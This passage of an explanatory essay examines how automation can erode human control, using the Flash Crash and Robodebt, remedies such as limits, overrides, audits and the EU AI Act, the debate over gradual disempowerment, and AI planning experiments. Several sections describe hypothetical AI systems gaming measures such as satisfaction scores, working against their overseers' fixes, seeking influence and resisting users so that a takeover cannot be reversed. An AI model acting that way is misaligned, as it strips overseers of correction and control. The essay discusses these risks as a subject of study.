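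An automatic safeguard at the exchange ended the fall in the futures market by pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds at 2.45 pm. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the most absurd share trades.

### Robodebt

Nobody wanted the Flash Crash. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, shows what can happen when people in charge pursue a goal that conflicts with their institution's purpose. It involved no AI either, only fixed rules and a lot of data.

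The Australian government pays unemployment and other benefits that shrink as a recipient's income rises. The amount depends on income in each fortnight, which recipients report themselves. For years, compliance officers had investigated reports that did not match the tax office's records, and could ask employers for details. In 2015 the minister for social services proposed a cheaper method as a budget measure, according to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that later investigated it. Software would compare the reports with the tax records, and recipients would have to explain any mismatch.

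According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the software took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had declared. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her A$26,000 in earnings averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year. If the benefit stops at that income, the software calculates that she must repay all A$6,500, although she owes nothing. To prove it, she may have to find payslips from several years earlier.

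Removing the officers' work let the government raise far more debts per staff hour, which looked like a large efficiency gain. But the department's wider job was to pay people what the law entitled them to. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each. The scheme also failed to save money, because the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

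The people who could have reset the scheme's goal had the information they needed but chose not to. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by an Australian financial regulator, notes that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, yet the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that numerous tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging during that time. The inquiry's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes public servants going to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings" and refers to dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

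Ministers wanted savings, chose a method and could have ended it on any day, so for them this was an abuse of control and not a loss of it. But recipients lost control over part of their own income, and voters lost the ability to have the law applied as parliament wrote it. Under the earlier system, officers had examined each case, and some of them might have noticed the mistake or refused to go along with it. A program could not refuse, so dropping human review removed a check on the people at the top as well as on the software.

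Robodebt also shows how people can recover control. A legal challenge led the government to concede in 2019 that the debts were unlawful, voters later elected a party that had promised an inquiry, and the inquiry had the power to question former prime ministers. This took years and depended on lawyers, judges and voters who were independent of the department. Premise 4 would be much more worrying if similar software had also taken over their roles.

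### Limits, overrides and halts

Each of these failures has possible remedies, so permitting AI to act does not have to remove what control depends on. It does so when the remedies fail or organisations decide they cost too much.

Operating limits, such as the ones Google placed on its cooling software, help with capacity. By Ashby's law, an operator with four remedies can manage a building in which only four things can go wrong, and limits reduce the number of things the software can do to the building. They work without anybody watching, but they cover only what somebody foresaw, and a series of permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. If an agent may make payments of up to £10,000 without a signature, it can still spend £900,000 in a hundred payments of £9,000. A limit on the daily total would prevent that, if someone thought to set it beforehand. Limits also don't correct a bad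 goal. Robodebt's software stayed within its rules, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's finding that it was "extremely rigid".

An override lets an operator step in, and it works if they know that something is wrong, know what to do instead, and have time to do it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Half an hour of manual work in an eight-hour shift would give up about 6% of the gain from automation, if the gain is the same at all hours. Simulators are less intrusive, but nobody can program one with a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge noted the irony that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She concluded that only an automatic response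 can handle failures that develop within seconds, and that people should not build the plant if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Trading halts give people time to find out what is happening and decide what to do. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short for people to think much, but long enough to interrupt the programs' reactions to each other. American regulators afterwards introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, these pauses stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, and investors struggled to value funds that held the shares because many of the prices they needed were missing. China had worse results in January 2016, when its stock exchanges began to halt trading whenever a main index fell by 5% and to close for the day at 7%. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. The halts ended trading early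 twice in the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

A halt also requires a process that can stop safely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft has to keep flying. An office can do without its cooling software for an afternoon. If a hospital, a port and a tax office all depend on agents, however, stopping the agents may do more harm than leaving them on. With too few people able to do the work by hand, those in charge would then be unable to stop the agents without causing that harm.

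### Sampling and audit

Checking a random sample helps people regain some sense of what a system is doing in a manageable amount of time. If a program makes a mistake in one decision in 1,000, a person who examines 3,000 random decisions has about a 95% chance of encountering at least one mistake. At 30 seconds per decision, that takes 25 hours, however many millions of decisions the program makes. If automation bias leads her to miss half the mistakes in her sample, she needs to check 6,000 decisions to have the same chance of catching one. She could reduce the bias by reaching her own answer before looking at the program's.

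Sampling works well for common mistakes and badly for rare ones. To have the same chance of finding a mistake that occurs once in a million decisions, she would need to examine about three million, which would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. That doesn't matter if the mistake costs a few pounds, but sampling is the wrong remedy if it poisons a city's water supply. An organisation can instead use software to pick out suspicious cases for people to review, as Anthropic does, but then people see only the cases the software flags.

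An audit also happens after the fact, so it can correct future decisions and perhaps refund the victims of past ones, but it cannot stop a share crash. The auditor also has to check the right thing. Checking whether Robodebt's software had divided each income by 26 correctly would have revealed almost nothing wrong, while comparing 100 debts with the recipients' payslips would probably have revealed the flaw within days. Somebody with authority would still have had to act on the finding, and for years the tribunals' decisions did not bring that about.

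### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes several of these remedies legal duties. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who receives public benefits. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

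The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed it. That law, published by the European Union, applies the duty from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that installs its software in time could therefore run it for years without having to meet the requirement.

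Article 14 mainly restores the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It sets no limit on how many decisions one overseer may be responsible for, so a firm could give a well-trained person an excellent screen but only a fraction of a second to review each case. Knowing about automation bias may not help her much either. In a widely cited 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. The article also does not let an overseer question the purpose of a system that works as intended. The Act might not cover a scheme like Robodebt at all, because the Act's introduction says it should not apply to software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

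Green would put the burden of proof on the organisation instead of the overseer. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it. This is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses the choice of goals. It would have required Australia's welfare department to show in 2015 that averaged incomes produce correct debts, which it could not have done honestly. A dishonest agency could still mislead the reviewers, and a system that was suitable when they approved it may become unsuitable as the world changes. The proposal also covers only governments. A private firm that held itself to the same standard would have to pay for the tests and wait for the results while its competitors went ahead.

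## From automated decisions to lost influence over the economy and the state

Robodebt ended because people outside Australia's welfare department could still act against it. According to premise 5, such corrections would stop working if enough organisations handed their decisions to AI, and people would permanently lose their influence over the economy and the state. No society has tried this, so the debate relies on arguments, historical comparisons and a few economic models.

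### Pursuing what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages on him and keep the ones that work. But trial and error is little use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the campaigner has helped. AI can run far more trials than people can, so it makes persuading Bob much easier but is less useful for helping him decide.

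Companies and governments face the same imbalance. Profit is a rough measure of what a company does for its customers, but Christiano expects that companies with powerful enough AI would eventually increase profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, or even by theft, which would be an example of Goodhart's law across a whole society.

People usually respond to a bad measure by fixing it, and Christiano thinks this would work for a while. Suppose the landlord of the office building sets his software to raise tenants' satisfaction scores, and it learns to send the survey on mornings when the building serves free coffee. He can forbid that, but if thousands of programs use tricks too complicated for him to follow, he has to buy another program to look for them. That program also needs a measure, such as the number of tricks it reports, and it may learn to report harmless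 ones. Other programs may also start working against his fixes, because these would lower their scores.

In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and the programs' influence on politics would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily.

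Christiano's essay also describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to a sudden takeover. He later clarified that this power-seeking is the main way the problem would become locked in, so he does not expect bad measures alone to make the loss permanent. When discussing the essay, he also said his median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

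### The six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument in which no AI system has to seek power. It consists of six claims:

1. The economy, culture and the state now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems that way explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
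3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

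### Influence that nobody exercises on purpose

Explicit influence, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, is easy to notice. Implicit influence exists even when nobody is trying to exercise it. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to educate children, who will later pay taxes. A general has a reason to avoid orders that his soldiers would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence does more than explicit influence to keep institutions serving people, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

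They put American consumer spending at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. They put payments for labour at about 60%, and say this share has been remarkably stable for over a century. People therefore do most of the buying and earning. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas wanted to earn a living, and she has the money because she does useful work too.

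Labour's share could fall without a similar fall in consumer spending, which includes everything people buy, whether the money came from wages, dividends or a pension. If wages disappeared and company owners spent all the profits on themselves, labour's share would fall to zero while consumer spending might hardly change. Much of the economic dispute is about whether this would happen.

One objection to the first two claims is that governments that depended entirely on human work have still enslaved and murdered people on an enormous scale. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. Dependence on people therefore limits how bad an institution can become and how long a bad one can last, without making it good. This is a weaker safeguard than "fairly aligned" in their first claim suggests, but losing it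 would still be dangerous.

### When work no longer brings income

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) shows in a formal model how labour's share of income could vanish even if wages do not. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, the economy automates every task that growth depends on, though it may leave some inessential work to people. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, while output keeps growing with the supply of computers.

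Suppose an economy pays 60 in wages and 40 to the owners of computers, and the owners' income grows by 20% a year while wages stay the same. After 20 years the owners receive about 1,530 and labour's share is below 4%, even though wages haven't fallen. The growth rate is made up, but if wages are fixed, any steady growth in computing income eventually shrinks labour's share to this level.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that people will stop earning wages but disputes that they will lose economic power. It argues that the law gives ownership of the computers to people, so if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can quickly build more computers to run more of them, and competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running the systems, leaving the AI systems nothing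 to save. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. Owners would not have to understand the new economy, because AI advisers could invest for them.

One defender of Kulveit and colleagues replied that the argument about wages would also imply that no company could ever grow, since competition pushes revenue down towards costs. In practice, some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size. The critic conceded that AI wages probably would not fall all the way to the limit, but expected them to come close.

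The defender also doubted that governments could tax AI income easily. An AI-run business that buys more computers might need them for its customers or might be expanding for its own sake, and a tax inspector would struggle to tell which. But governments already have this problem with companies run by people, and they still collect a lot of corporation tax.

The objection about ownership is strong, but ownership protects only owners, and the critic says that only a small fraction of people would own enough to matter. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that AI would make this inequality permanent. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return. At 20% a year for 20 years, £10,000 becomes about £383,000 and £10 million becomes about £383 million, so the richer investor still has 1,000 times as much. Someone who started with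 nothing still has nothing and can no longer work their way up.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The best-known reply to the ownership objection is a historical comparison. Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, points out that when the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, which should have favored people with so much wealth. Yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy was at best a minor force.

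Millidge gives several reasons. Factories earned much higher returns than land. Most of the growth went to new firms, which were hard to invest in early and often grew from small loans without a rich backer. Landowners knew what a field was worth to a farmer but had little idea what it was worth to a factory owner, so they charged too little rent and industrialists kept the difference. Even investors had little say over how managers ran the business.

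Small losses also compound. If existing owners lose a fraction *ℓ* of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, after *n* rounds they have (1 − *ℓ*)<sup>*n*</sup> of it left. Their share halves after 69 rounds if they lose 1% a round, and falls below 1% of its original size after seven rounds if they lose 50%. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of the new value, and that faster growth would shorten the rounds.

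Some readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that most noble families lost their position and that people remember the ones who kept it. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the aristocrats lost their share to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share in the same way, the money would have to go to AI systems that can hold property or to companies that no person directs.

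The law does not currently let an AI system own anything, and the critic sees no reason why competition would change that. A person can let an AI system make money unsupervised and still own the proceeds. Millidge partly agrees. He sees little direct commercial reason to build AI that works for itself, and expects such AI to come from mistakes, malicious people, or companies gradually allowing more autonomy. Another reader added that if AI reliably served its owners, the right comparison would be an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital also had the same share of workers and industrialists devoted to enriching them.

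Millidge's point about managers applies even if AI owns nothing. Someone saving for a pension may own a tiny part of several hundred companies, but she cannot tell any of them what to do. In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit gives a British example. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from officials who began collecting customs duties for the king around the thirteenth century. The king then had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money. The tax authority still collects in the king's name, but he no longer has much say over what it collects and cannot spend the money.

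A commenter answered that British kings were forced to give up their power. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to their predecessors. The monarchy is therefore a poor precedent for a peaceful loss of control, but it still shows that a title can survive for centuries without the power that used to come with it. Shareholders' legal rights would likewise not prove that they were in charge.

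In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit criticises economists writing about a world with human-level AI for changing a few numbers but assuming that the basic structure stays the same. An economist who commented on the post agreed, and said that journals resist papers with unfamiliar assumptions. The criticism applies to Restrepo's model, which still has wages and GDP. But a future too different for economic models may also be too different for lessons about kings and landowners, so the criticism does not favour Kulveit's side.

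### Whether buyers would still decide what gets made

The critic argues that if people keep most of the money, they will also decide what the economy produces. AI might make nearly all films, news and advice, but companies would still produce what human buyers wanted. Some people would get hooked on content that harmed them, as already happens, but others would see them doing badly and copy those who were doing well.

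Kulveit replies that economists usually take people's wants as given, although culture largely creates them. A company that makes most of what people watch and read therefore shapes demand as well as responding to it. He adds that influence over ideas does not require money. In his example, people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power run anonymous accounts about American politics and affect what the world's richest man thinks. The critic answers that people would own the AI systems that made the culture, and so would control this influence too. But the owner of a clickbait company may want only the income and not care what its audience comes to believe.

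A commenter suggested a limit to such influence. A story or video can only be so absorbing, and a small budget may be enough to get close to that maximum. Suppose groups that want people to stay in charge pay for 1% of all content, and groups that favour AI pay for the rest. If both can make equally absorbing material, people can choose the message they prefer, and the difference in spending hardly matters. This argument would fail if extra spending kept making content more persuasive, or if people never came across the 1%.

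The critic does accept one of Kulveit and colleagues' points about culture with little reservation. Until now, an idea that stopped its followers from working or raising children tended to disappear with them. If machines can keep an economy going and spread the idea, that limit no longer applies. The critic still expects buyers to reject such ideas, because people have strong instincts against dying and would have plenty of money.

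### A state that can do without its citizens

Governments depend on people for tax revenue, for soldiers and police, and for officials who write and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could reduce all three kinds of dependence. If AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would have less reason to look after its citizens' education and health. Automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and automated surveillance might stop the crowd from gathering. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing laws meant.

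Their closest real example is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and give less attention to everyone else. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. Today's democracies would also start with such institutions. However, Norway still needed its citizens to staff its schools, courts and army, and a state run by AI might not.

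The critic largely accepts this part of the argument but concludes that the likely result is rule by a small number of officials, executives and owners, because those who control AI systems keep their power if the systems follow instructions. The critic cannot see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control of such systems. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes the related argument that AI that replaces labour gives society less incentive to care about people and makes existing powers more effective and harder to remove.

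Kulveit replies that the few dozen people at the top of a state don't really control it, and often serve the institution more than they direct it. He asks whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the institution, ministers might end up approving whatever it prepared. If it served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. The critic asked why the ministers in the first case would not notice and change the system's goals. Robodebt gives each side some support, because ministers never lost control of it but tribunal rulings failed to stop it.

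The disagreement matters less for premise 5 than it seems to. If 50 people ran every army and large company through obedient AI, humanity would still have influence, but nearly everyone alive would have lost theirs. The loss could also last longer than under past dictatorships, because the rulers would not need soldiers and workers, who have sometimes turned against dictators. The critic guesses that a future in which even the powerful lose control of reliable AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic says this guess came from a couple of days' reading and rough notes. If it is right, premise 5 is much less likely to hold for presidents and billionaires, but the risk for everyone else is not much lower.

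### Bad incentives and borrowed remedies

The fourth claim is based on the fact that the economy already rewards some harmful behaviour. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence government policy and public attitudes. AI could help such a company find persuadable politicians and write a different advertisement for every customer. The critic wants more concrete cases, such as a strong incentive to stop producing food, and finds the pressure weak in the examples that come to mind. This criticism is fair because Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe how the pressures work and say little about how strong they would be. However, incentives can do serious damage without threatening the food supply, as they did in the tobacco industry.

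People normally use one institution to correct another, as when the state regulates tobacco companies. The fifth claim is that this may only move the problem from one institution to another. Suppose AI removes most wages, and the government responds by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. People can then afford food and rent, but they rely on a government that needs them less than before. A government that wanted to silence a group of critics could stop their payments.

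The critic answers that the state could give everybody a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the return. At 4%, £500,000 would provide £20,000 a year indefinitely. No later parliament would have to vote for this income, but one could still take the money away. One of the paper's defenders observes that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives on her savings and cannot find work may starve. The critic says property already depends completely on the state, which is true, but if a government seizes it today, people still have their wages.

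Whether failures spread also depends on how strongly the systems affect one another. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on some scale, and each point lost in either the economy or politics reduces their influence in the other by half a point. The total economic loss is then 10 + 2.5 + 0.625 and so on, or about 13 points. If each point lost reduces influence in the other system by 0.9 of a point, the total is about 53. If the reduction is a full point or more, the loss keeps growing until no influence is left. Nobody has measured these effects, and they could also help people recover, since a gain in political influence would bring back some economic influence. The critic asks why three systems that start out in decent shape would not keep each other that way.

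### Getting richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people are still well off, and may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

Suppose people's total income triples from 100 to 300 while the economy grows from 100 to 30,000. Their share falls to 1%, but they can buy three times as much if prices stay the same. Millidge expects something like this, with people enjoying comforts that today's billionaires cannot buy. But if AI-run companies need land and electricity, they can outbid people for both. If the price of electricity rises tenfold, people's tripled income buys 30% as much electricity as before. Ordinary buying and selling can therefore turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment without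 anyone intending it.

The critic thinks this could be prevented, because keeping everyone alive and comfortable would take a tiny part of such a large economy, and nearly everyone would have a strong reason to act if people were going hungry. A defender replied that the owners of that economy might prefer to use the resources for something else, such as machines they regarded as humanity's successors. That is possible, but the argument for absolute disempowerment then depends on a change in the owners' values as well as on competition.

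A slow process should also leave time to respond. The critic argues that work on gradual disempowerment can largely wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and will have powerful AI to help them. With a sudden takeover or a coup, by contrast, it may be too late to respond once the danger is obvious.

The objection works best against absolute disempowerment, which people would notice. Relative disempowerment looks like prosperity, and the critic agrees that AI advisers may be less likely to give enough warning of it. Kulveit and colleagues propose making it easier to spot by measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. These measures would show how much work people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back.

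A gradual loss of influence could still happen quickly. Millidge imagines a transition of many decades or even centuries, which would give several generations of voters a chance to change course. Christiano, in the discussion of his essay, suggested that only about a year might pass between things going wrong and a takeover by machines, and a legislature could easily spend that long on one law.

Having time is also useless if people can no longer reverse what they have done. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano gave two reasons why reversal might be impossible. People would have no other system to turn to, and the one they had would be powerful enough to stop them. By then, he said, almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would oppose the change, and most of those would be AI systems. The first reason requires only that the AI be hard to replace, as in a hospital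 or port that no longer has enough staff to work by hand. The second applies only if the AI resists its users; if it doesn't, a rich enough society could still go back, though doing so might be extremely expensive.

### What the two sides really disagree about

Much of the dispute depends on how strongly the leading countries and companies compete. The critic thinks only a few of them will lead in AI, so only a small number of people have to agree to hold back. They are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing ahead, but both do better if neither races than if both do. Repetition can make restraint stable, as it did for the two petrol stations.

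The other side replies that the leaders would still have to divide the benefits of cooperating, and no division is obviously right. Some might also accept a deal that gave them a hundred years of wealth and power and left everything to their AI afterwards, and their rivals would then need to do the same to keep up. The critic also tried to build the best case for the other side by imagining a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. In that world, one country's AI could not verify another's without inspecting its code and training data, which no country would allow for fear of losing secrets. More rivals therefore strengthen the argument for a lasting loss, but fewer rivals make it more likely that a small group ends up in charge.

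The two sides also differ on whether ownership gives people real control over what they own. It does if owners can learn what a company is doing, order a change and replace managers who refuse. AI could make this easier by giving each shareholder an adviser that reads every document the company produces. It could also make this harder if the company's own AI is faster and better informed than the adviser. The examples of the aristocracy and the pension saver show that people often own things without controlling them, but better advisers might still fix this.

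Finally, they disagree about whether it is enough to align each AI system separately. Kulveit and colleagues say it is not. The critic believes the last step of their argument fails without misaligned AI, because leaders with truthful, capable advisers would learn that they were about to lose control and would try to prevent it. The critic adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be a good outcome anyway. Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit accepts that his argument fails if it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but he thinks the argument still works if it means only that a system does what its developer wants and approves.

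On this narrower meaning, Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger argument. Each petrol station's pricing program could do exactly what its owner asked, and the programs could still cost drivers more than the stations gained. But the example does not show that the harm would last. A regulator with an equally capable AI system might discover the high prices within a day and end them.

The critic also doubts that AI would stay only moderately aligned for long, because companies could have millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, work on improving alignment. Carl Shulman made a similar objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything. In either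 case, a long, slow decline would be unlikely.

The defenders answer that people may know how to build a better system and still not use it. If the safest AI is slower or more expensive, a company under pressure may choose another. Customers may prefer an assistant that flatters them, and political leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. The critic found a version of this scenario more convincing than expected but did not think it likely, because companies need accurate AI for their own work and their staff would have good reasons to want the truth.

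## Whether AI should be allowed to direct social outcomes

People could also choose to give up direction. A government might, openly and with good intentions, let an AI system pursue a social goal such as shorter hospital queues, fairer taxes or honest public contracts. The case for doing so depends on whether the system could know enough, whose goal it would serve, and what would give it the right to decide.

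### Hayek, Lange and the planner's problem

Economists argued about what a planner can know long before anyone proposed using AI as one. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange suggested that a socialist planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything left unsold, much as a market does.

The best-known argument against planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. A planner who had all the facts about resources and preferences would only need to calculate the best plan, but those facts are scattered among millions of people, and much of what they know concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. Similarly, a lorry driver may know that the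 baker takes deliveries at the back door before seven. Statistics leave out such knowledge because they lump together things that differ in small but important ways, as when a firm's ten lorries are counted alike although one struggles on hills.

Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and canneries use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or another industry has found a new use for tin. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though nobody has ordered them to.

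This is an argument against a single AI planner, but it also gives little support to the view that people should consciously direct society. Hayek saw the problem as how to "dispense with the need of conscious control", and he called it a marvel that prices can guide people who mostly don't know why those prices have changed. An economy of competing AI agents that respond to prices might fit his argument well, as long as people still decided what they wanted from it.

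Lange's reply, *The Computer and the Market*, appeared in 1967, after his death. He wrote that a computer could now solve the planner's equations in less than a second, which made the market look like a calculating device from before the age of electronics. He argued that markets are slow, that they can swing between glut and shortage, and that every price change makes some people richer and others poorer. But he conceded that some problems would be too large for any computer, and that planners would still need the market to confirm their forecasts for consumer goods. He thought computers would be most useful for long-term investment, because today's prices are a poor guide to an economy that the investment will change. Planners would pick a quantity to maximise, such as the growth of national income, and the computer would work out the plan.

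Lange and Hayek were largely answering different questions. Lange assumed that the computer would already have the equations to solve, while Hayek argued that nobody has the numbers that go into them.

### What AI changes

Even the calculation is harder than Lange expected. In a 2012 essay, the statistician Cosma Shalizi considered a planned economy with about 12 million goods. The time standard methods need grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of goods. If a computer could plan for 12,000 goods in one second, it would need 1,000<sup>3.5</sup> seconds, or about 1,000 years, to plan for 12 million. This obstacle is probably not permanent, because computers have since become faster and planners can take shortcuts if their plan only has to beat the market.

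AI helps more than faster computers did with Hayek's half of the problem, which is gathering local knowledge. Phones already transmit every lorry's location, and a language model can read drivers' messages to each other. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in a 2025 essay, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, that AI can turn local, unwritten knowledge into a form that companies can store and move, and can process far more of it than a human manager could. Both changes would favour central control.

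Some knowledge, however, does not exist until somebody has to choose. A shopper may not know how much she values an early delivery until she sees that it costs £3 extra. People also have reasons to mislead a planner. Suppose ten depots each need eight lorries and the planner has 80 to give out. Each depot asks for ten to improve its chances of getting through a busy week. In a market, a depot would have to pay for the extra two. An AI planner could also charge for lorries, but it would then be running a market. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who considers "digital socialism" a fantasy, has argued that more data and better algorithms do not remove problems like these.

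### Taxes learned in a simulated economy

In 2020 Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce used AI to design income taxes. Their system, the AI Economist, simulates workers who collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Some are better builders than others. A planning program sets the rate for each income band at the start of each tax year, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers learn to earn more under the taxes, while the planner learns which taxes raise its score.

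That score was equality multiplied by productivity. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount of money and 0 when one worker has all of it. If productivity falls by 20%, the score stays the same if equality rises by 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The researchers chose this trade-off. If they had squared productivity to give it more weight, equality would have had to rise by 56% to offset the same loss, and the planner would probably have learned different taxes.

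The learned schedule scored 16% higher than one based on the work of Emmanuel Saez, a leading economist of taxation, even though the workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income. But when the researchers tested an AI-designed schedule on people playing a version of the game online, it scored only about the same as the Saez-based one. It did better on another measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

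The smaller advantage among real people fits Hayek's argument, though one experiment cannot show that missing local knowledge was the cause. The AI Economist's planner had trained on simulated workers whose motives the researchers wrote themselves, and who could not emigrate, bribe an inspector or vote. A finance ministry would also need a simulation, because it could not run thousands of practice tax years on its citizens, and that simulation would contain only what its designers knew to include.

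### A rule that players voted for

Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried using people's preferences as the goal. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), groups of four played an online investment game for real money. Each player received coins, often in unequal amounts, and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. After trying two rules, the players voted for the one they preferred.

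Suppose one player has ten coins and puts in five, while the other three have two coins each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By the fraction of their own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then had a program search for the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. The rule it found resembled the last one in the table, but it returned almost nothing to players who had put in less than about half their coins. New groups of real players preferred it to each of the three standard rules in the table and to the decisions of human referees.

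The researchers decided that the rule with a majority of the players' votes should win. In the example, three of the four players gain from the last rule and the fourth gets back half of what she put in, so maximising votes does little to protect her. Koster and colleagues recognised this danger and said that they were not proposing government by AI. Each contest also had only two rules, which avoided the circular majorities behind Arrow's theorem. Players could judge a rule within minutes by counting their coins, whereas voters may need decades to learn how a pension reform has affected them.

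### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than either experiment, at least officially. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with the rank of minister. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but the government gave no details of how people would oversee it. El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that Rama also said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, whose job was to process data and provide fast answers.

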